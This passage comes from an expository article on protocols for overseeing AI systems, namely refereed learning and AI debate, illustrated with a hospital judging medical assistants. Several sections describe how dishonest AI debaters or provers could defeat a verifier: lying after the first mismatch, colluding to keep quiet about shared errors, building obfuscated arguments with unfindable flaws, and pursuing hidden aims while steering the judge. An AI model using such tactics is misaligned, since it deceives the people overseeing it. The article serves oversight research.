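With $\eta = 0.001$, each developer still does about a million experiments, ignoring constant factors. Canetti and colleagues reduce this number by also allowing a multiplicative slack of $\alpha = 1 + \varepsilon$. The laboratory then draws on the order of $(1 + 1/\varepsilon^2)/\eta$ pairs, runs both models on them and keeps only the pairs on which the models disagree. The developers do experiments on about $1 + 1/\varepsilon^2$ of these. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the same $\eta$, the laboratory runs the models on about 100,000 pairs, but each developer does only about 100 experiments, again ignoring constants.

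### Why very accurate models defeat sampling

Both protocols need more samples as $\eta$ shrinks, and very accurate models require a tiny $\eta$. Suppose there are a trillion possible protein pairs. Model 1 is wrong about 1,000 of them and model 2 is wrong about 3,000, with 500 errors in common. Model 2 makes three times as many mistakes, but a million random pairs would almost certainly include no mistakes by either model.

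Pairs that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the choice, since they count equally for each model. The models disagree on only 3,000 pairs. Model 1 is wrong on 500 of these and model 2 on the other 2,500. If the laboratory could draw nine of the 3,000 at random and test them, the majority of results would favour model 1, the better model, about 99% of the time.

The same argument works whenever one model's loss is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times the other's. Let $c$ be the probability that both models are wrong, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the probabilities that only model 1 or only model 2 is. If $L_2 > (1+\varepsilon)L_1$, then

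$$u_2 - u_1 = L_2 - L_1 > \varepsilon L_1 = \varepsilon(c + u_1) \ge \varepsilon u_1,$$

so model 1's share of the errors in the disagreement set, $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, is less than $1/(2+\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 47.6%. Telling 47.6% from an even split takes about 1,200 experiments for a 95% chance of choosing correctly, and this number stays the same however rare the errors are. (With the more cautious constants in the proof, it is about 21,000.)

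The difficulty is drawing a random pair from the disagreement set. If the laboratory ran both models on random pairs, it would test about 330 million before finding one on which they disagree. It can't rely on the developers for examples either, because the developer of model 2 would send the 500 pairs where only model 1 is wrong.

### Counting with the help of a liar

Canetti and colleagues solve this by first having the provers count the disagreement set. Their "certifiable sum" protocol lets a verifier find the total of a function over a huge number of inputs while evaluating the function at very few of them.

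In an example with eight protein pairs, numbered 1 to 8, the models disagree on pairs 2, 3 and 7, so the true count is 3. A dishonest prover claims 4. The verifier makes that prover split the claim into one count for the first four pairs and one for the last four, which must add up to 4. The honest prover then says which count is false, and the verifier makes the dishonest prover split that count again.

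| Round | Pairs in dispute | Liar's count | Liar's split | True split | Part the honest prover picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 5 to 8 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 5 to 6 |
| 3 | 5 to 6 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 5 |

After three rounds, the liar has committed to the statement that the models disagree on pair 5. The verifier runs both models on pair 5, finds that they agree, and rejects the claim.

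Splitting the counts differently wouldn't have helped the liar, because if a total is false and the parts add up to it, at least one part is false too. The honest prover can always find that part, so the dispute narrows to a false claim about a single pair. The verifier also runs the protocol with the roles reversed. The liar may then dispute any part of the honest count, but each of those numbers is true and the final check will confirm it. The verifier accepts the total that survives.

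Each round halves the number of inputs in dispute. A model that takes 100 yes-or-no facts has about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, and 100 rounds are enough to narrow the dispute to a single input.

Couteau and colleagues' protocol for physicians who sometimes disagree also halves a list repeatedly, but the hospital picks each half at random. In the example above, random picks would have reached pair 5 only one time in eight. They would almost never find a lie about one input among $10^{30}$. If an opponent who knows where the lie is picks the halves instead, the lie is always found.

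### From counting to choosing

Once the verifier knows the disagreement set has three members, it can draw one fairly. It picks a random number from 1 to 3, say 3, and asks the provers for the third member in numerical order. The honest prover answers "pair 7". The verifier runs the models on pair 7 to confirm that they disagree, and uses certifiable sum again to confirm that exactly two members come before it. If the dishonest prover had offered pair 3, this count would have been one and the verifier would have rejected the pair. Because the verifier chose the number at random, neither prover can influence which pair is drawn.

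If some inputs are more common than others, the verifier picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the provers have to name the input at which the running total of the probabilities passes that number. The verifier confirms the running total with certifiable sum. Canetti and colleagues call this certifiable sampling. They think it may be useful beyond refereed learning, since it lets a verifier sample from distributions it couldn't sample from alone.

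In the full protocol, the verifier first finds the total probability of the disagreement set. If this is zero, it may choose either model. Otherwise it draws inputs from the set, in a number that grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$, obtains their ground-truth labels and picks the model with fewer errors. Whenever it needs a label, a model's output or the probability of an input, it asks both provers. It checks only the first answer on which they differ, so it looks up at most one value itself. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the chosen model's loss is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the better model's, with no additive slack.

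The provers have to know the ground truth for the sampled inputs. For the two protein models, each developer would do about 1,200 experiments if $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the laboratory would do at most one. If the developers can't do experiments, the laboratory has to do all 1,200, but they can still help it find the right pairs.

Certifiable sum could in principle also verify a rate claim. B's rate of dangerous advice is the sum of the probabilities of all dangerous conversations. Two opposed provers could therefore establish the rate exactly, with no sampling error, if they had scored every possible conversation.

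### When some errors are worse than others

Suppose the models predict how strongly two proteins bind, so an error can be small or enormous. A model might predict almost every pair perfectly but be wildly wrong about one, and that error could make it the worse model overall. Sampling uniformly from the pairs on which the models disagree would probably miss that one.

Canetti and colleagues therefore sample each input in proportion to its probability times the distance between the two predictions. If the predictions are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth, so this sampling picks out the worst errors more often. The verifier calculates each model's share of the combined error on each sampled input, then chooses the model with the smaller average share.

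The guarantee is weaker here, since the chosen model's loss is probably within a factor of $3+\varepsilon$ of the better one's. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the two models' losses, where model 1 is the better model, and let $\mu$ be the average distance between their predictions. The distance on any input is at most the sum of the two errors, so model 1's average share is at most $L_1/\mu$. The average distance is also at least $L_2 - L_1$. If $L_2 > (3+\varepsilon)L_1$, then $\mu > (2+\varepsilon)L_1$, so model 1's average share is below $1/(2+\varepsilon)$, which is less than half, and the verifier will probably choose model 1. If model 2's loss is only twice model 1's, this argument doesn't apply and the verifier may choose the worse model.

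### What the verifier must be able to look up

The verifier may make only one query, but Canetti and colleagues prove that it must be free to choose which one if the additive slack is small.

Suppose the laboratory can't order experiments and only receives results for random protein pairs. Suppose also that one of two models is perfect, and that they disagree on only one pair, which comes up with probability $\eta$. The dishonest developer behaves exactly as an honest one would if the other model were perfect. The laboratory therefore has the same two conversations whichever model is perfect, and it can't tell which is right until that pair appears in its sample. This takes on the order of $1/\eta$ results, or about a million if $\eta$ is one in a million. If the laboratory could order a single experiment, it could settle the question by testing that pair.

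The verifier must also be able to look up how probable an input is. Suppose everyone knows the ground truth, and each model is wrong about one input, a different one for each model. The first input comes up with probability $\eta$ and the second never does. The model that is wrong about the second input is better, but the dishonest prover claims the probabilities are reversed. If the verifier can't look up either probability, it has to sample until the first input appears, which again takes on the order of $1/\eta$ samples.

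The verifier needs the probabilities only for the much finer comparison, not for the simple protocol, where the number of samples grows with $1/\eta^2$.

### How much the provers may have to compute

The provers may have to search all possible inputs to find the disagreement set. Suppose they have only black-box access to two models, one of which is perfect, and each model answers yes to a single secret input among $2^d$ and no to everything else. Nobody can tell which model is perfect until they query one of the secret inputs, and finding one takes on the order of $2^d$ queries.

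Reading the models' code doesn't remove the problem. Canetti and colleagues prove this by turning any fast protocol for choosing between models into a fast method for solving 3-SAT, the formula problem from the first section.

We can make two models from any formula $\varphi$. The first answers yes if the facts satisfy $\varphi$ and fact 1 is true, and the second if they satisfy $\varphi$ and fact 1 is false. We toss a coin to decide which model to treat as the ground truth, then run the protocol, playing the verifier and both provers. If nothing satisfies $\varphi$, both models always answer no, so the verifier's choice matches the coin half the time. If something does satisfy $\varphi$, the models differ, and only the one the coin picked has zero loss. Any multiple of zero is zero, so with $\eta = 0$ the verifier has to pick that model at least two thirds of the time, whatever $\alpha$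 is. Repeating the experiment enough times shows whether the verifier matches the coin more often than chance, and so whether anything satisfies $\varphi$.

If the provers and the verifier were always fast, this would solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The argument depends on $\eta$ being exactly zero. In the protocols with additive slack, the provers' work grows only with the size of the sample.

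The provers can also avoid the exponential search when each model is a junta, a function that depends on only a few of its inputs. If each model depends on at most $j$ of the $d$ facts, the provers need to try at most $2^{2j}$ combinations to find every disagreement. For $j = 10$ this is about a million, however large $d$ is. A verifier working alone would need on the order of $2^j$ queries, so the provers still help.

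The verifier can learn from the provers which facts matter. For each relevant fact, a prover sends two inputs that differ only in that fact and that lead the model to give different answers. The verifier confirms this with two queries, so a dishonest prover can't add an irrelevant fact to the list. The honest prover won't leave out a relevant one. However, a language model's answer can depend on almost any word in a long conversation, so there is little reason to expect this shortcut to work for B.

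### What it takes to be the honest prover

The theorems assume that at least one of the two provers follows the protocol, although the verifier may not know which. The other may do anything. Kol and Raz also assume that the provers can't talk to each other during the protocol.

This assumption requires the honest prover to be sincere and also to know how large the disagreement set is, which half of a false count contains the lie, and what the experiments would show. A sincere developer that gets an experiment wrong is no longer following the protocol, and the laboratory may dismiss it as the liar. A developer could also be sincere about B without knowing what B would do on some inputs. How an honest opponent could acquire that knowledge is a separate problem.

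The assumption is most dangerous where the two sides agree, because the verifier accepts those answers without checking them. If both companies' physicians overlook the same drug interaction, the hospital won't learn of it, although a spot-check of one company's list by the hospital's own physicians might have caught it. The companies could also both choose to keep quiet about a problem. If assistants A and B give the same bad advice about a drug, the error doesn't affect which of them is better, so neither company gains by mentioning it. The hospital could then correctly identify the better assistant without learning that both are bad.

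Real companies are unlikely to follow a protocol out of honesty alone. Canetti and colleagues say the guarantees "appear" to hold even if both provers are strategic, as long as their goals are opposed. They argue that each prover does best by offering the best model it can and never contradicting itself in a way the other could demonstrate. This requires large enough rewards for having its proposal adopted by the verifier or exposing the other's inconsistencies, and harsh enough penalties for being inconsistent itself. They also note that one of the refereed-delegation protocols is in commercial use, in an application where competing provers have a financial reason to tell the truth. Their argument seems plausible, but it is informal and not one of their theorems.

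Strategic provers need separate treatment because the simple protocol can fail when both developers are willing to lie. The laboratory does one experiment at the first mismatch and then trusts the winner completely, so the winner can tell the truth until its opponent gives a wrong answer and then lie about everything else. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the laboratory finish by asking the loser which of the winner's answers were false and checking one of them. This requires one more query and relies on the loser still wanting to win the argument, so the two companies must not be colluding.

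### Which assumptions fail for a chatbot

The protocol for very accurate models requires the verifier to see where the models disagree. This is easy if both answer yes or no. Two chatbots rarely give the same reply word for word, so they disagree on nearly every conversation, and sampling from the disagreements saves nothing. The hospital is interested in conversations where exactly one of the two replies is dangerous, but only physicians can recognise those. The provers could still count them, but they would have to score every possible conversation first. It would help to compare the assistants on a narrower task, such as deciding whether to send a patient to an emergency department.

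The probabilities are another problem, since nobody can look up how likely a patient is to type a particular message. Gray-box sampling avoids this by using invented patients. Each conversation is generated from a random number, so the parties can treat that number as the input, and every number is equally likely. But then the hospital learns only which assistant is better for invented patients.

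Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, but the rule of checking only the first mismatch requires each query to have one fixed answer. The parties can meet this requirement by fixing the random numbers the chatbot uses for each reply.

They can't fix physicians' opinions in the same way. If two honest companies' physicians give opposite verdicts on 1% of 10,000 conversations, the companies' lists will differ in about 100 places. The hospital's physicians would settle the first difference. Under the protocol, the hospital would then believe the winner about everything else and treat the other company as a liar, because of a single case on which reasonable doctors differ.

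For real patients, then, the hospital can use only the simple protocol. It can draw past conversations at random without knowing their probabilities, and both companies can score them in a reasonable time. To tell 0.3% from 0.1%, each company would still have to score about a million conversations, because the second company saves the hospital's physicians work but doesn't make a random sample more precise. The hospital should also have its physicians score a few dozen of the mismatches instead of one. If they nearly always side with the same company, the other is probably careless or dishonest. If they side with each about half the time, the companies may just disagree about what counts as dangerous, and a second prover can't resolve that by pointing to a false entry.

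## Can debate check claims that need human judgement?

Suppose assistant B reads a patient's 3,000 pages of medical records and advises her to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation. The company says this advice was responsible. In refereed learning, somebody can look up the ground truth for any input, but no experiment or program can determine whether advice is responsible. Physicians have to judge that, and they might need days to read the records and the research on the drug properly.

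Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers. They point out that some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs fail for computations that consult such a black box, including the theorem that a single prover can settle every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Two competing provers can avoid this problem because the verifier only has to judge the point on which they disagree.

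### A game between two debaters

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play against each other, much as programs have learned Go. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting.

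"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters who are asked where to go on vacation. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first debater says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has no further argument that it expects to change the judge's mind. A full justification would be a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but a debate follows a single path through it, so the judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If both debaters always choose their best reply, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree.

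To find out how far this could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human with a fast program $H$ that answers yes or no. With one debater, the program can answer yes if there is some statement $x_0$ that convinces it. With two, it can answer yes if there is a statement $x_0$ that convinces it whatever the opponent replies. A longer debate about a question $q$ comes down to whether

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = \text{yes}.$$

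If the number of turns in a debate can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The judge with two lawyers in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* can settle the same class of problems.

But perfect play may require unlimited computing power. Suppose the debaters disagree about how many prime numbers have at most $n$ binary digits. As in certifiable sum, the critic repeatedly names the half of the range whose count is false, until the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime. To identify that half, the critic must know how many primes it contains, and no real computer could work that out for large $n$.

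### When the judge runs out of patience

A debate can also fail because the judge stops listening too early. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this in a simple model called a feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the debaters take turns revealing one feature each. They don't lie, since the judge could check and penalize a lie. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose it strategically. The judge stops after each debater has revealed $N$ features.

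If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, either debater can reveal them all, and the judge will reach the correct answer. With even one more feature, the judge may be completely wrong.

Suppose it is safe to stop the blood thinner only if 20 conditions hold. This patient meets all 20, but the judge initially gives each a 50% chance of holding. Each debater may reveal ten facts. The honest debater shows that ten of the conditions hold, while its opponent reveals irrelevant facts, such as the patient's shoe size. The judge then puts the probability that all 20 hold at $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one answer takes more evidence to support than the other.

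They describe two other ways debate can fail. In an unstable debate, each new fact can reverse the judge's opinion, so whoever speaks last may win. In a debate with distracting evidence, a dishonest debater can mention an alarming test result that a later test corrected, and the honest debater has to waste a turn explaining the correction.

Debates work better if each fact counts independently for or against the claim. Each fact then shifts the judge's belief, measured in log-odds, by a fixed amount. Both debaters present their strongest facts, and the order doesn't matter. The judge can still be wrong if one side has more evidence left over when the debate ends.

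Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of the speakers. If this greatly changes the result, the debate is probably far from the truth. But passing the test isn't very reassuring, because in the blood thinner example the order makes no difference and the judge still ends up almost certain of something false.

In a real debate, unlike in this model, the honest debater could claim that all 20 conditions hold and challenge its opponent to name one that doesn't. The judge would then need to check only one condition. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical to the success of debate. However, these claims help only if an honest opponent can find the condition that fails.

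### Arguments with errors that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters can often prevent this by building an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says it does, because a standard test shows that the number isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number $X$ and argues in two steps that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. At least one of these steps must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which one, it could use this ability to find the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for a number this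 size. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong but that it can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors. But for every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

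A dishonest debater can follow a quite general recipe. It picks a sub-claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then repeats this with further sub-claims. Eventually it has either a true conclusion or a set of plausible but false assumptions from which it can argue for almost anything.

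Suppose the advice to stop the blood thinner was wrong, and both debaters can tell because they have learned from millions of similar records. The company's debater defends the advice with an argument of 1,000 steps, of which 999 are correct. The opponent can't find the bad step, and a physician who checks one at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the advice was instead right and all 1,000 steps are correct, a dishonest opponent can still say there must be an error somewhere. In both cases the physician sees a long argument, an opponent who says it is flawed but can't say where, and a few steps that look fine.

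Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws. This is possible if the argument is short enough, or if it stays valid unless many of its steps are wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This seems especially true of an experienced physician who can see that a patient is about to get worse.

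### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem in their 2023 paper by requiring the debaters to write out their arguments in full. In the simplest version, the debater that makes a claim (the proposer) writes down every step, each of which is either mechanical or a question that a human could answer. The other debater (the critic) predicts how a human would judge each step and names one that is wrong. A human then judges only that step.

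Doubly-efficient debate gets its name from limiting the work of both the debaters and the verifier. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than it would take to solve the problem honestly. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. A human checking a contract drafted by an AI system would have to read only a few sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

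If human judgements are consistent, an honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does.

This scheme uses human judgements only during training. After that, the critic would examine each answer without human involvement, and users would accept the proposer's answer unless the critic objected. A hospital using such a system would be trusting the critic to keep objecting when it should.

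Physicians also disagree with one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a version of the protocol that allows for this, in which a human's answer to a question may vary and the proposer states the probability of a yes at each step. It works if small errors in these probabilities can't change the conclusion much, and a constant $K$ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to them. The number of human judgements again doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can be very large. As *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the protocol, the verifier settles a disputed probability by averaging $192\,d^2 \log 100$ judgements, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. Even with $K = 1$, this is around 20 million judgements. The constants are probably loose, but no hospital could follow the protocol as written.

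Doubly-efficient debate covers claims for which the proposer can write out a complete argument that humans could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own reasoning is short. For example, a system that writes software would have to explain in detail why every piece of its code works, and the critic would have to check the whole explanation.

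### Estimating instead of pointing

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first released in 2025, in which the debaters break a claim into parts as they go, so nobody has to write out the full argument. The protocol's main idea is that the opponent no longer has to find the error.

The prover splits its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

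The argument for the wrong advice about the blood thinner has 1,000 steps and one hidden error. The estimator could give each step a 99.9% probability of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The prover needs to show that one of the estimates is clearly wrong, but it can't locate the error either, so it can't show which one.

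But an honest prover has nearly the same difficulty. If all 1,000 steps are correct, each probability should be 100%, but the difference between 99.9% and 100% is too small to win the debate. The protocol can't distinguish the two arguments, so it rejects both.

The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only claims that they can support with a stable argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims can't greatly change the conclusion. The prover must also be able to determine whether the sub-claims are true. A dishonest prover still loses on average if its argument is unstable, so the stability requirement makes the protocol less useful without making it less safe.

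The guarantee against dishonest provers is weaker than in doubly-efficient debate. It describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses a response. For every dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average without using much more computing power, but the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct this estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires knowing the prover's strategy.

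"On average" here means across the distribution of questions. A prover trained this way should answer all but a small fraction of them honestly, but the advice about the blood thinner might be in that fraction.

The original version of the main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake. The corrected version, which appeared in July 2026, defines stability using the probability of each sub-claim on its own.

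### Keeping arguments from being too fragile

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of claims. In their main example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Suppose 99 studies examine whether patients should stop this blood thinner before an operation. The proposer says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are sound and support stopping. If the main claim is false, at most 49 are sound and support stopping, so the proposer must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. The critic can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing in advance which sub-claims are false, and has at least a $17/66$ chance, or about 1/4, of finding a false one.

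Now suppose the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 studies support the claim. One bad study among these 50 would reverse the majority. If only one is bad, checking one of the 50 at random has a 2% chance of finding it, and the critic may have to check all 50.

Li and colleagues let the critic reject the second argument for being too fragile. Their protocol works like this:

1. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. These answers must imply the main claim under a rule that both sides accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
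2. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the critic picks a sub-claim at random, and the proposer has to split that one in the same way.
4. After $d$ rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim. The proposer wins if its answer agrees with the human's.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. Call a set $S$ of sub-claims critical if reversing the proposer's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. The critic gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$, so that every critical set has a total weight of at least 1, and makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

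$$\text{sensitivity} = \min_{t \ge 0} \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every critical set } S.$$

With 66 supporting studies, every critical set includes at least 17 of them. The critic can give each supporting study a weight of $1/17$, for a total of $66/17$, or about 4. With 50 supporting studies, each one is a critical set by itself and needs a weight of 1, so the total is 50.

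The critic picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the main claim is false, the sub-claims that the proposer answered wrongly form a critical set, since correcting them all would reverse the conclusion. The weights in that set sum to at least 1, and all the weights together sum to at most $\rho$, so the critic picks a wrongly answered sub-claim with probability at least $1/\rho$.

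The same reasoning applies in every round. To decide whether a study is sound, the debaters may have to consider its statistics, then the data behind the statistics, and so on. If the proposer's original answer is false, a debate with $d$ rounds and a sensitivity of $\rho$ in each has at least a $\rho^{-d}$ chance of leading to a false answer at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4 and five rounds, this lower bound is one in $4^5 = 1{,}024$, even though a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels ends in $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, sub-claims. If every majority were as narrow as 50 out of 99, the bound would be one in $50^5$, or about one in 312 million.

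If each debate has a one in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, the parties would have to run about 3,070 debates to catch it with 95% probability, and each debate would end in a human judgement. The critic might reduce the work for humans by predicting their judgements, as in doubly-efficient debate, and asking a physician only about sub-claims it expects the physician to reject.

Li and colleagues restore the stronger guarantee. An honest proposer always wins if it can find a sufficiently robust argument and knows the answers to its sub-claims. An honest critic wins with high probability against any false claim if the debate runs often enough. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both. The guarantee also holds for each claim, not just on average over many, so it would cover the claim about this particular patient's blood thinner.

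However, many true claims don't have robust arguments. If the evidence is split 50 to 49, an honest proposer has to find another way to support its claim or lose. Arguments that need every condition to hold are fragile too. If the advice was responsible only if ten conditions all held, the sensitivity is 10, and five levels of such conditions would require on the order of 100,000 checks. Showing that the advice was irresponsible is much easier. If only one of the ten conditions failed, the sensitivity is 1, because the critic can go straight to that condition. This kind of debate would therefore often be better at confirming that advice was bad than that it was good.

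### Human judgement as a black box

A better protocol wouldn't remove this limit if it also treated human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues prove that for any argument with $d$ levels and a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at every step, a verifier and an honest critic together need at least $0.9\,\rho^d$ judgements to be right 95% of the time. With five levels, that is about 920 judgements for a sensitivity of 4 and about 280 million for a sensitivity of 50.

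The proof resembles the earlier argument about a company that changes just enough of a model's replies to make a true claim false. Suppose the verifier and critic ask for $m$ human judgements, where $m$ is far smaller than $\rho^d$. Then there is a set of judgements that would reverse the conclusion if humans answered differently, but the verifier and critic would notice the difference only if they asked for one of them. The probability of this is small, at most $m/\rho^d$. The theorem assumes that the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different, because if they were all the same, a single human judgement would answer them all.

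The bound counts the critic's queries as well as the verifier's. A critic that predicts physicians' answers can save the physicians' time, but it still has to make all the predictions. Doubly-efficient debate can therefore require very few human judgements and still be impractical for a huge argument.

Treating human judgement as a black box means each answer provides no information about the others. The theorems about a single prover and polynomial memory avoid this limitation by using the exact description of the computation. Doing the same for physicians would require something like the source code of their judgement, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. Physicians' answers to similar questions are surely related, and a protocol might be able to exploit that, but nobody has yet designed one that does so for realistic debates.

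One debater may also be enough for some robust arguments. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that constructs single-prover proofs for computations that consult a black box. One version works if the computation's result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. Another requires the answers to follow a simple algebraic pattern, which human judgements are unlikely to do.

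### How much the judge has to read

The judge's reading time is a much smaller problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the number of bits of the input and the debaters' messages that a judge must inspect to decide who is right.

Suppose a circuit of $m$ logic gates can compute the answer to a question. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes about $\log_2 m$ bits, and then checks its output and two inputs. The judge therefore reads at most

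$$\log_2 m + 3$$

bits. For a circuit with a trillion gates, this is about 43.

The debaters can also apply this method to the judge's own work. If deciding a debate takes a long calculation, one debater can do it and the other can point to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that efficient debate can solve. They also prove that if the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the input, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. They say the judge reads about 20 bits for inputs of this size however complex the problem is, but their upper bound grows with the size of the circuit, so the judge may need to read somewhat more. Choosing bits at random lets the judge read at most about three fewer.

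These numbers don't mean that a physician could judge the advice about the blood thinner in a few seconds. The debaters in this model have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the faulty gate. The question also has a precise mathematical definition, and the paper leaves human judgement as an open problem. Deciding whether a study is sound may take an afternoon, much longer than reading a bit.

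Even honest debaters can choose which true statements to make and in what order. Holland and colleagues argue that debaters may use this freedom to pursue other aims while still leading the judge to the right verdict.

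## Does debate help real judges?

The guarantees for debate depend on a human answering the last, small question correctly. Most experiments have tested a looser setup, in which two debaters exchange a few short speeches and a judge who knows less than they do reads everything and picks an answer. The experimenters know the right answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

Some experimenters give the debaters an advantage by letting them read a text the judge can't see. Others show everyone the same material and choose a less able judge, such as a person with no training in the subject or a smaller AI model. The second design is closer to the hospital's problem, because physicians there can read all of assistant B's advice but may lack the time or knowledge to evaluate it.

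### What debate has to beat

If a judge picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time after a debate, we can tell whether the debate helped only if we know how often the judge would have been right without it. The most common comparison is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, such training teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

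In open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend. Suppose an AI model answers 75% of drug questions correctly, and a nurse who can't check its answers always believes it. The nurse will be right 50% of the time in ordinary consultancy, because the model has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases, and 75% of the time in open consultancy. If the nurse is right 70% of the time after a debate, debate does better than ordinary consultancy but worse than open consultancy.

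Ordinary consultancy suits cases where an expert may be dishonest, but few real advisers are wrong half the time. Open consultancy is closer to how people use a chatbot, though it reveals little about an adviser that lies rarely and skilfully. Experimenters also compare debate with the judge's unaided answers. If the judge can see all the material, debate is useful only if it improves those answers.

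Early results depended heavily on whether the judge could see the evidence. Michael and colleagues had people, mostly from New York University's debate team, argue about science-fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. Debaters could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, but there was no difference between the two when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two influential studies from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from judges and found that debate helped. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when weak AI judges could see the whole problem. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments may therefore have come from showing judges new evidence rather than from helping them check arguments.

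### People as judges

Judges often have opinions before a debate starts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, and GPT-4o argued with access to sources. Judges were right 63.2% of the time before a debate and 70.1% after it. With consultancy, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

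The overall change under consultancy was small because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched about 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges were less likely to abandon a right answer in debate. Among those with mainstream views, this happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Among sceptics, debate's advantage in final accuracy was only 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

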